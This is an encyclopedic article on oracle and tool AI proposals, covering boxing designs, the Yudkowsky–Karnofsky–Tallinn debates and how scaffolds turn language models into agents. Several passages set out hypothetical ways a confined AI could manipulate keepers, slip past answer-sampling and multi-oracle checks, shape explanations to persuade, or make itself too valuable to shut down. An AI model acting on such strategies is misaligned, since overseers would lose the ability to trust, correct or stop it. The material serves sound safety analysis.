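# Oracle AI proposals and why AI systems that act have mostly displaced them

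## What oracles, tools and agents are

An oracle AI is an AI system that answers questions and, by design, affects the world in no other way. Researchers concerned about the dangers of very capable AI have discussed the idea since the 2000s, and some have proposed similar ideas under other names, such as tool AI. They hoped to get most of the benefit of a superhuman intellect while people still made the decisions. Most of the systems that AI developers now present as their most advanced also write and run programs, operate web browsers and finish long jobs with few pauses for permission. Whether systems that act have displaced oracles depends partly on the facts and partly on what the terms mean, because people use nearly all of them loosely.

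In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reasoned that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, that its goals might be flawed, and that a general solution had proved harder to find than expected. An oracle seemed to make the problem easier. Someone who asks one for a new drug design can have chemists check the answer, ask a follow-up question or discard it, and nothing happens in the world until a person acts on the design. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applies similar reasoning to machines that carry out orders. As *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarizes it, anyone who plans to confine such a machine tightly might do better to deny it the access it needs to act and ask it for blueprints instead. Armstrong and colleagues still warned of "considerable challenges" even with this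 narrow approach, and Bostrom noted that people could misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

### The route planner and the car

When a traveller asks a program how long the drive to the airport will take at five o'clock and it answers "fifty minutes", the program has served as an oracle. If it lists three routes with their times and tolls, and leaves the traveller to pick one, change the settings or close the window, it is a tool, meaning an AI that works out and displays options for a person to use or discard but does not carry them out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool in a 2012 critique, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He said tools and agents differ only in the last step, when a tool displays the best action and an agent executes it.

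If the same software controlled a self-driving car, the traveller could say "take me to the airport", and the car would drive there, park and wait. Bostrom calls this a genie, an AI that carries out one command and then waits for the next. A sovereign, in his terms, pursues open-ended aims on its own. A car with the standing aim of getting a household wherever it needs to be would check the family calendar, turn up early when it rains and recharge at night, all without being asked. A sovereign need not be powerful, despite the name. *Superintelligence 15* notes that an AI that held down an ordinary office job would also count as one.

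Genies and sovereigns are both agents. An agent here means an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. An answer-only system, by contrast, produces output that a person must act on. This category includes oracles, tools and plain predictors, such as a system that forecasts traffic.

These categories overlap. Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one, and either kind might offer a preview of what it is about to do. A self-driving car that shows its route and waits for the passenger's approval is close to being a tool. He also thought that each kind could more or less emulate the others. A driver who follows an oracle's directions without thinking makes much the same trip as the self-driving car. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies oracles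 as a subtype of genies, presumably because a request for an answer is one kind of command. Bostrom also allowed that an oracle might be either a tool with no goals or a rational agent that can act only by giving answers, so "answer-only" describes a system's output but leaves open how it works inside.

### Agency by degrees

"Agent" is the least settled of the three terms. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the literature, finds no standard definition, and compares the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which stresses independence from the user. Anthropic's definition requires a language model (a program that predicts and produces text) to direct its own process and use of software. A fixed script that books a taxi every Friday arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.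 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets more requirements than either: planning towards goals, tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and "little to no human oversight".

Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree and organise the field around five dimensions of it. Three distinctions matter most in the dispute over oracles: which actions the system can take, how many steps it takes without approval, and whether its developers trained it on the results of its actions.

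In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) sort the actions of AI systems into five levels, and the route planner can operate at all of them. At the first level, it works only from the map its user supplies. At the second, it can run calculations in a sealed-off workspace. At the third, it can look up live traffic but can't change anything. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as pencilling in a taxi. At the fifth, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Safin and Balta point out that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, no matter who authorised it.

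*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) gives this a mathematical form. ("Oracle" there has its older meaning in computer science, a black box that a program can query.) Wang models the environment as a set of states with a rule f, where f(e, u) is the state that follows when the system takes action u in state e. An answer by itself does not change e, so after a wrong one the system can usually just query again. A wrong action can lead to a state from which the goal can no longer be reached, which Wang calls goal loss, unless the system can return to an earlier state and try something else. When every path to the goal carries that risk at step after step, more attempts do not guarantee a good result.

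What opens actions to a language model is mostly ordinary code. On its own, the model turns text into more text. A scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. It runs in a loop:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the task and a description of the tools on offer.
2. The model produces text, which may include a request in a set format, for instance to run a file or open a web page.
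3. The scaffold picks out the request, carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model.
4. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the scaffold reaches a limit.

*SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "scaffold" to mean every part of an agent that is fixed code, from the standing instructions to the routine that extracts the final answer. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave each agent a language model to train further, a test to prepare it for, and ten hours on a single processor. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, inside a scaffold named Claude Code, wrote, debugged and ran programs and fetched data from the internet. In a chat window without tools, the same model could only have described these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the increasingly powerful agents of the preceding year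 to advances in combining models with tools.

A system that can take many actions may still need permission before taking any of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, and names its five levels after the user's role. If the system drives a car, an operator orders each manoeuvre. A collaborator plans the route with the car, and a consultant answers when the car asks which road to prefer. An approver lets the car drive but must confirm before it crosses a toll bridge. An observer watches and can brake if necessary.

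A system's reach can vary independently of how much human approval it needs, as two of Safin and Balta's examples show. Their "supertool" can alter official records, but only when an official triggers each operation. Their "autonomous monitor" reads new legislation around the clock, unattended, and posts briefings to a dashboard. The monitor has almost complete autonomy but is still an answer-only system, because someone has to read the briefing and act on it. Rankings that put both properties on a single scale produce odd results here. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) places a system that only makes suggestions one level above a system that executes a single bounded task on command.

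"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for an arrangement in which a person must approve or perform each consequential step. An oracle is the extreme case, since the person performs all of them. In other systems, the designer chooses where the person steps in. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which halts the work at a fixed point whatever the system has produced, from an escalation, which the system triggers itself, for example when its confidence in an answer drops below a threshold. Escalation spares the reviewer many routine approvals but relies on the system to detect when it needs review. The main drawback of any such arrangement is the time it takes from the person. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a daily check-in would take little time, but that requiring a person to understand every internal decision could make things very slow, perhaps too slow to compete with systems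 that run unsupervised. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee control. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over.

The distinction based on training is harder to see from outside because it depends on a system's history rather than what it can do now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes today's method as pretraining a large model and then adding further training, extra computation when the model is used, and scaffolding.

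Pretraining means training a model to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a large fixed body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 1/2 and about 4.6 for 1/100. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a contract, a proof or a recipe. The fixed text matters to the oracle debate because a prediction cannot change what comes next in it, so this kind of training does not reward predictions for their effects.

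Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The system tries an output or a series of actions, a person or a program scores the result, and the training program adjusts the weights towards whatever earned reward. Training maximises expected reward, regardless of how the system earns it. A car that learns this way, at first in a simulator, makes thousands of trips and keeps the habits that shortened them, which could include taking side streets or forcing cyclists aside. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) discusses RL alongside imitation learning, in which the system learns from demonstrations of the task. A planner trained only to imitate a million recorded journeys would drive much as those drivers did, bad habits included, but its training would not have rewarded it for finding new ones.

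Developers can use RL on a system that doesn't act in any obvious sense. For example, they can reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, in which case the answer is the action and the person's reaction is the result. This training pushes the chatbot towards answers that have a certain effect on people, even though all it can do is answer. Several terms in oracle research come from the worry that training can do this. A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of what it predicts once people hear it. For example, a forecast of a jam on the ring road may prevent the jam by sending drivers elsewhere. If a planner is rewarded for forecasts that match the traffic after drivers have heard them, training may favour forecasts that make themselves true. One proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only on occasions when nobody reads its answer. Consequence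 invariance is the broader property that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about.

### What it would mean for agents to win

*Superintelligence 15* already asked which kinds of AI would "win out" if developers built them in parallel for similar uses. The answer can depend on the measure. In a given city, most transport engineers might work on driverless cars and driverless rides might bring in most of the revenue, while nine in ten travellers still look up a route and drive themselves, and both groups arrive equally quickly. Agents would then lead in what companies build and what customers pay for, but not in what people use, and neither kind of AI would perform better.

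Actual figures for building, spending and use can diverge in the same way. Building may far outpace use. Safin and Balta describe the highly autonomous system with power over official records as the field's theoretical prize, but also as the design with the highest barriers to practical deployment. Spending can also differ from use, because agents consume so much computation. Wang notes that two requests of similar length may require very different amounts of hidden work, with one needing a quick lookup and the other a long search with repairs and checks. A few people running agents could therefore account for a large share of a developer's revenue, or of all the text its models process, while most customers continue to ask questions.

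Comparing the performance of systems that advise and systems that act requires a test that both can take. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It suits agents because it scores finished tasks. There is no equally simple measure of how well a system advises a person who then does the task, and a comparison that leaves that person out will tend to favor the agent.

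Any count also depends on the definitions used. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers is agentic by Wang's definition, because even read-only access to an outside environment is enough. Under the definitions used here, it is answer-only because its user still has to book the taxi.

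## Early proposals for a superintelligence that only answers questions

The idea of asking a superintelligence for answers is older than the name "oracle". Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk Opportunity* (2012) credits the mathematician I. J. Good with one version. In 1982, Good suggested that people might have to build a superintelligence first and then ask it to solve problems in ethics. The timeline also credits the writer Vernor Vinge with objecting in 1993 that physical confinement would probably not hold such a machine. Much of the later discussion took place on mailing lists. The Extropians list, launched in 1991, hosted hundreds of debates about future technology, but its subscribers agreed to keep the early years private, so the first person to propose a machine that only answers questions may never be credited. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the later debate, attributes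 the name to Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Oracle AI* entry tentatively attributes the idea itself to him.

By 2005 the name was in use on SL4, another mailing list about advanced AI. A contributor named Michael Wilson described an oracle as Bostrom's preferred option, and thought it looked much easier to build than anything proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) replied that "preferred option" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion, but he saw a potential advantage in an oracle's goal. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would remake the world in line with humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Bostrom thought it would be easier to specify a goal such as finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and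 sources of information, and printing it on ten pages. If simple rules could also prevent crude disasters, such as the machine converting the universe into computer hardware, people could ask it for cancer drugs and, before building a more ambitious AI, ask what would happen if they did.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that an oracle's goal was much harder to write than it sounded. He wrote that people kept reinventing the oracle, usually saying that it would need no goals because it would just answer questions.

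Yudkowsky replied that answering a hard question means finding one of very few good responses among a vast number of possible ones. Even a ten-letter word is one of about 141 trillion strings of that length, so a system that finds the right one has narrowed the field by about 47 bits, where each bit halves the possibilities. A superintelligent oracle would have to be at least this selective in gathering information, interpreting it, choosing a method and (in the designs he had in mind) rewriting its own code. It would therefore have to contain a powerful optimisation process, one that reliably hits targets chance would almost never hit, whether or not anyone called this a goal.

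Yudkowsky then argued that powerful optimisation has unplanned side effects. Natural selection, for example, favoured only replication, but it produced humans, who have altered much of the Earth's land. A machine that optimises for answering questions might do best by filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. In LessWrong's summary of the argument, an oracle might turn everything outside its box into computing hardware so that it can answer more accurately, killing everyone in the process.

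The claim about selection is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the claim about danger. Bostrom's own example of a narrow superintelligent oracle, according to *Superintelligence 15*, is a calculator. It picks the right ten-digit number out of billions and never seeks more hardware, because its engineers did the optimising and the device only carries out their design. Training can similarly do the optimising by searching for good weights, and the resulting model may do little planning of its own. Going from "something selected this answer" to "the system will seize resources" requires the further assumption that the system chooses among actions in the world according to how much they would improve its answers.

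That premise fits the self-improving, goal-driven machines people imagined in 2008. In Muehlhauser's taxonomy, which LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry summarizes, these are "True Oracular AIs", as distinct from "Oracular non-AIs", which answer questions without being agents of that sort. Yudkowsky's argument applies in full to a system built around an explicit goal. It applies to other systems only if a strong enough search amounts to having a goal, as Bostrom later argued about tool AIs. An oracle that does original research would fall between the two types, because it has to decide what data to fetch and how long to work, which means choosing among actions.

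Builders who accept that the oracle needs a goal might put it in a sealed box. Yudkowsky answered that the people who talk to it are not secure either, a worry he has also explored through role-played experiments in which one person plays the confined AI and another guards it. His imagined opponent then writes the restriction into the goal, assigning infinite negative utility to any effect the oracle has on the world except through its answers. Utility is the score by which the system ranks its options.

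Even thinking has physical effects. As the machine computes, electrons move and a disk spins, and their gravity shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron. Chaotic systems such as the weather can turn disturbances that small into large ones. Every option therefore carries some nonzero probability p of a forbidden effect. Since p × (−∞) = −∞, every option gets the same score, and the machine cannot use the goal to choose between them.

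Yudkowsky admitted that the version he attacked was silly, although he had heard people propose it. The obvious fix is a finite penalty that grows with the size of the effect and ignores changes as small as a neutron's width. Someone then has to define which effects count, who "the programmers" are, and "what they meant by the question." These definitions have to hold up even if a far more intelligent system uses categories its makers never thought of. Bostrom's five-second wording avoids the infinite penalty because it lists permitted means instead of forbidden effects. It still relies on the machine to interpret "these circuits" as its makers do, and it doesn't limit the effects of the ten pages once somebody reads them.

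This objection depends almost entirely on the system having an explicit goal. A calculator warms the desk it sits on, but nobody has to specify which warming counts, because the calculator doesn't rank its options by their effects. The ten pages are a problem for any design, since a reader can act on a harmful answer however it was produced.

Yudkowsky's remaining objection concerns the questions people might ask, such as "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" A correct answer requires a full understanding of what is right, and Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to give a machine that understanding. He called the question "FAI-complete", a play on "AI-complete", which describes problems that can be solved only by solving all of AI. FAI stands for Friendly AI, his term for an AI that fully shares human values. If an oracle could answer the question, its makers would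 already have solved the hard problem, and he asked why they would still need human questioners. An oracle that couldn't answer it might produce a plan without warning that the plan would destroy something people value.

The argument seems to confuse knowing what is right with caring about it. An oracle might predict very accurately what a panel of thoughtful people would call right and have no drive to bring it about, much as a historian can explain a creed she rejects. Its makers could then get an answer without building a machine with good aims. But they would also have to trust the answer, and the code of a perfectly ethical AI would be extremely hard to check. The same difficulty affects any system, with or without an explicit goal, whose advice people follow on matters they can't judge for themselves. It is much less serious when the question is whether a molecule binds to a protein.

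In the comments under his essay, Yudkowsky wrote that Bostrom was one of the few people he did not disagree with lightly, so every year or so he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would provide. He didn't claim that building one was impossible, but he thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI" because its builders would still have to do all of the theoretical work. In a later passage, which appears in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, he said he did not completely deny a difference in safety, but he objected that the oracle idea sounds safe in English while making the mathematics only slightly easier.

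### The Oxford designs

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, developed the idea most fully. *Thinking inside the box*, published in the journal *Minds and Machines*, proposed a general architecture for an oracle and criticised various ways of controlling it. A shorter companion report from the institute, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the basic design as a confined AI that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages.

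The companion report contains the most direct reply to Yudkowsky. In its thought experiment, libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups each try to build a safe AI. If the AI acts on its own, each group has to put most of its values into it, and the results will differ. If it is an oracle, they can all agree that safe means staying in its box and answering accurately. The report then uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing, as a heuristic for difficulty. Human values take a very long description, which an oracle doesn't need, so by this measure a safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" than a safe oracle.

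This is a good argument that an oracle needs fewer values, but it is weaker as an estimate of difficulty, because the short phrase "stays in its box" may not be short in code. The report describes how hard the phrase is to define. The definition of staying in must allow waste heat to leave but forbid a laser aimed at the outside, and the definition of "the oracle" must cover exact copies, slightly altered copies and programs that behave the same way. Armstrong repeated the claim in a post, *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, and one reader replied that part of the difficulty might move to the questions. The reader thought that phrasing a question so that the answer is what you want seemed like the same kind of problem as getting an AI to do what you want.

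The safeguards begin with limits on what the system can do. The companion report suggests a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker and explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off. It favors simple barriers over sophisticated ones because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced lock but, without limbs, could not break down a wall. Builders can also restrict what the oracle can tell people. If it may say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, whereas a probability to three significant figures carries about ten. Conveying less per answer would lengthen the time it needs to manipulate anyone, but a patient system could still steer people through the content of its answers. Operators might also reset it after every run to stop some long-term plans from forming. Restricting what the oracle is told is less promising, according to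 the report, because every question gives away information and nobody can calculate how much.

Shaping the system's goals is harder, but the report predicted that most future progress would come from this work. One approach is to program explicit rules. These require definitions of space and time that the machine can't reinterpret, because a rule that permits something in the last microsecond of a person's life becomes permission to kill if the machine can redefine a microsecond. Another is to train the system with human feedback, which lets it learn concepts that nobody can define. But feedback also teaches it which responses lead people to give rewards, and so trains it to manipulate them. A third approach is to write a utility function directly. Builders could discount the future so steeply that long plans aren't worthwhile, or use Armstrong's "utility indifference", which adjusts the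 function so that the system is indifferent to the consequences of a chosen chance event. If the event is the detonation of the explosives, the system gains nothing by disarming them. The report also discussed making an oracle indifferent to what its answers do to people, an idea that researchers developed into full designs from 2017.

*Thinking inside the box* also discusses which questions are safe to ask an oracle and which psychological weaknesses it could exploit in the people involved. The companion report warns that an oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, or hand over technology with hidden flaws. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off. For these reasons, the report says that boxing alone could never make a superintelligence safe.

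*Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The companion report is more pessimistic about control methods, calling the review of them "a generally discouraging exercise", but it makes a stronger claim for oracles, holding that they are "strictly safer" than general AIs and that high-intelligence AI research should move towards them. "Strictly safer" is plausible if one compares the same machine with and without a box and assumes that its keepers are equally careful in both cases. But they may be less careful with a boxed machine because they trust it more. The report also concedes that anyone who could write a fully safe utility function for an oracle could most likely write one for an AI that acts, and would then not need the oracle.

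### Checking the answers and trusting the questioner

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated oracles more as something to bargain with. He argued that an oracle whose goals differ from its owner's might still be useful. *From Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, records one of his reasons, which is that some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Nobody has a practical method for factoring a 600-digit product of two large primes, but a computer can multiply two proposed factors instantly. The questioner can check such an answer without knowing the oracle's goals.

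How useful this is depends on how many important questions have answers that are easy to check. Arbital suggests that people might be able to build a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, but finds no way to use it to save the world. A drug design is harder to check than a factorisation, because a trial can show that patients recover this year but miss an effect that appears in twenty years. A forecast of what a new AI would do, one of the uses Bostrom suggested in 2005, is harder still. *Superintelligence 15* points out that any preview of a large and complicated future must leave most of it out. If the system misunderstands what people care about, it can't reliably choose which details to include.

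The companion report suggested testing a sample of the oracle's answers. Operators would ask only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, then pick a thousand of the oracle's answers at random and check them exhaustively. If all thousand were right, the operators could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.3%. That would be reassuring about honest mistakes, but a system that lied only once in ten thousand answers would pass this test about nine times in ten, and one such lie might be enough to cause serious harm. The method also limits the oracle to saving people time on problems they could already solve.

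Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie succeeds only if they all tell the same one, which is unlikely if they differ in design and don't know each other's motives. It is far more likely if the oracles are alike, since they may then settle on the same lie independently. This check also conflicts with limiting oracles to short answers. Two dishonest oracles that write ten pages each will probably contradict each other somewhere, but if they can answer only "yes" or "no", their lies about the same fact will always match.

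None of these checks helps if the questioner is the danger. Wilson had already argued in 2005 that asking an oracle for a plan lets it reshape the world through the asker. He called making one generally available "hopelessly naive", though he thought careful researchers working in secret could use one to reduce risk. Bostrom agreed that someone would have to restrict who could ask. He replied that every approach faces the problem of who controls the first powerful AI, and that an unwise asker who had no oracle would presumably build an unsafe AI directly. This second point does not apply to people who could question an oracle but could never build an AI themselves.

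By 2014 Bostrom acknowledged that an oracle might give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and that it offered limited protection against foolish use. He considered oracles that refuse to answer when they predict disastrous consequences. This might help, but the oracle would need some standard for what counts as a disaster, which brings back some of the values it was supposed to do without. He also thought the safety ranking of oracles, genies and sovereigns was less obvious than it looked, partly because some depend so heavily on a single person. In the reading group's discussion, the science writer Clay Farris Naff went further, arguing that the prospect of a dictator controlling the machine was a reason to want it to have some autonomy, including the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

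### What became of the programme

Nobody has built the superintelligent oracle these works describe. Later research took up only part of the plan, mainly the system's incentives and which questions were safe to ask. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry collects posts from 2011 to 2020, including Armstrong's contest offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle and a defence of oracle research by Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher.

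Some of the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness* have held up better than the plans for bunkers. One warned that rivals with faster machines would overtake anybody whose AI had to wait for people. Another predicted that the first oracle would not answer questions but would take in past data and forecast what came next, and noted that getting it to address a question would not be trivial. Pretraining on text produces roughly this kind of system. The companion report also called it "very possible" that the first self-improving AI would learn mainly from human feedback. Developers now train chatbots this way, so the report's warning about manipulation applies to products in everyday use.

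## The tool AI dispute and Drexler's AI services

Yudkowsky and the Oxford researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to give an oracle a safe goal, but they mostly assumed that an oracle would have some goal. Karnofsky questioned that assumption. He first argued the point at length in 2011, while evaluating the Singularity Institute's work. He was debating Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the institute.

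### A program that prints its prediction

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an exchange that began with a phone call on 10 May and continued by email until late June. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, was also on the call and suspected that concepts such as "friendly AI" would not apply to whatever people ended up building.

Karnofsky asked why a computer that could work out the results of different actions shouldn't simply report them. Tallinn answered, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008, that the machine might seize more hardware to work out its answer. Karnofsky replied that computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight without rewriting their own code or acquiring anything. He thought that once people understood how to turn data into predictions, a computer could overtake them at that too. He had in mind a two-line program that ran a prediction function on some data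 and a hypothetical action, then printed the result.

Tallinn distinguished three cases. If the system couldn't predict the effects of changes to its own code better than its makers could, it was not much more powerful than they were. If it could, and made the changes, it was the self-improving machine that the institute feared. If it could but didn't make them, it was safe only until someone connected it to a "master program", a trivial loop that repeatedly queries the system for the next step towards a goal and carries it out. The loop needs no intelligence of its own because the system supplies it. In Tallinn's example, the loop queries the system for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

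The scaffolds that later turned language models into agents are much the same kind of loop. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a loop would probably be easy, but he didn't expect people to want one. He wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, and that connecting them was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person."

Karnofsky worried more about the person asking the questions. He thought a good enough planner would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, including superweapons. Tallinn pointed out that groups with competing planners would be under pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for humans. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner would probably win before a contest developed. His answer assumes that one system is powerful enough to win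 by itself. If several developers have similar systems and none is that powerful, the waiting time matters a great deal.

Karnofsky later wrote out a fuller version of his program, which he called the "Google Maps AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In simplified form, it runs as follows:

```
utility = scoring rule built from the user's request
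for each action in all possible actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = utility(outcome)
    if score is the highest so far, keep this action
report(best action)
```

The data are fixed, and the last line opens a display where the user can explore the plan's likely consequences. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to do anything that existing people and computers could not. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the same one, and later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems underneath.

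By the end of June, Tallinn had restated Karnofsky's view as a chain of claims: the first AGI would be a planner of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He took Karnofsky to be at least 99% confident in the whole chain. Tallinn's own confidence was below 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky said this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough. He thought narrower AI tools would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI.

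### The critique of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) published the argument on 11 May in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. The post distinguishes tools from agents by their instructions. Both are first told to calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent is then told to carry out A, while a tool is told to summarise the calculation, including what A would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well.

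If programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose either version of the second. Karnofsky's example was Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson spoke its answers on television, but it could have displayed its top candidates and their scores instead.

He also distinguished tools from the oracles he had read about, which were either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool wanted nothing, and neither of its instructions told it to maximise P in the world. It would therefore have no reason to trick anyone, though it might misread a request and rank a bad option first.

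Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because practically all software could run as a tool and usually did. He also thought, though he was "not highly confident", that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before executing any. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed the institute, read a draft and called the tool argument incorrect, but conceded that the institute had not answered it in clear writing.

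Karnofsky was partly right that the steps can be separated. In a language model, the last step is cleanly separate because the scaffold carries it out, but the earlier steps are not. In the 2011 emails, he had expected people to work out the human prediction method and program it into better hardware, which would give them a prediction function they could read. Developers instead train a network whose weights have no marked boundary between predicting and scoring.

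*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his answers to expected objections. Critics had told him that a system might need new data to score its options well, and that fetching data is already an action. He replied that a tool should take its data as given and, if it needed more, show the user what to collect and why. He conceded that, over time, people could let it skip the reviews that experience had shown to be unnecessary. Each of these relaxations is sensible, but after enough of them the system gathers information and moves on to the next step without asking, and its owners have an agent that nobody decided to build.

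Another objection was that people would build agents to outrace their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone this reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, because it would only slow them down. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair point against relying on the theory, but he didn't dispute that people would race.

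### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had replied by August 2012. He called Karnofsky's tool a "planning Oracle" and said that it would have to understand what the user wants, model the world, find a plan and explain it, but that Karnofsky had not said how it would do any of these things.

The loop evaluates every possible action, but even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. A plan with fifty steps and ten options at each step has 10^50 versions, so any real planner has to skip nearly all of them, and the plan it reports depends on its shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Anyone can calculate what a given sequence of moves will do, but researchers took about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are enough to solve any position and that some positions need that many. To do it, they invented new methods and ran them on a cluster of computers.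 A planner that outdid people on problems like this would also have to do original research and write its own programs, which would make it much less like a calculator.

Explaining the plan is no easier. A chess computer's full explanation of why a move is best would be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm how the protein will fold. The system could be required to produce plans that people can understand, but it would then need a way to score its explanations.

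Yudkowsky argued that each simple way of scoring explanations goes wrong. Suppose the score rewards explanations that leave the user with accurate beliefs. In an example adapted from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program tells him that he will certainly die soon. He loses hope and kills himself, which makes the forecast accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the score rewards good outcomes, a false explanation that leads the user to act well scores higher than a true one. If it rewards happiness, the program might do best by persuading the user to take drugs.

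All three failures depend on the program choosing its explanations by their effect on the user. Karnofsky's code doesn't require this, since its last line could be a fixed display routine, such as one that draws a route as a coloured line on a map. A fixed display works for routes because people understand roads and travel times. But for a plan to reform a country's banks, something has to choose which of the many consequences to mention. A system that learned to do this from people's ratings would be open to Yudkowsky's objection.

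The prediction function has a similar ambiguity. A commenter in the 2012 discussion noted that "the outcome of action A" could mean what happens if people carry out A or what happens if the program outputs A. The first interpretation scores a plan by its value if people adopt it. The second, assuming a rejected plan is worth nothing, multiplies that value by the chance that people adopt the plan after reading the program's report. A plan worth 100 that one reader in ten would accept scores 100 under the first interpretation and 10 under the second. A plan worth 20 that nine in ten would accept scores 20 and 18. Under the second interpretation, the worse plan scores higher because people are more likely to accept it, and the program can raise any plan's score by making the report more persuasive.

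In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise by asking whether an efficient approximation of AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical formula for an ideal agent, could run as a tool. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, by combining a huge number of programs. He said nobody could tell whether a given program represented the world as atoms, cells on a grid or something stranger, so nobody could extract a forecast in human terms. Karnofsky answered that ordinary software doesn't work the way people think either, and engineers still build usable interfaces for it. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would already be hard to explain its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of doing so.

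Yudkowsky's most practical objection was that Karnofsky had misjudged what software normally does. Computers reallocate memory without asking, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, factory robots move parts, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People mainly notice programs that talk to them, but these are a small share of all software. In most cases, consulting a human isn't worth it. He added that AI researchers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in better driving directions.

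This seems right about software, and it doesn't depend on any claim about superintelligence. But the programs he listed, such as fuel controllers, act within very narrow limits. They show that people readily delegate routine decisions, but they are weaker evidence that people would delegate the running of a company.

### Plans that turn a tool into an agent

Armstrong also replied in 2012, in *Tools versus agents*. He imagined asking a superintelligent tool how to prevent human suffering. Its list might start with many ways to kill everyone, then many ways to lobotomise everyone, and never reach a plan that anyone would want. People could reject that list and correct the system. But a real plan would consist of steps like funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, so people would have to rely on the tool's summary of where the steps led. Armstrong thought the summary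 was nearly the whole problem. People couldn't fix it by grading sample summaries, because they wouldn't know what the underlying plans would do.

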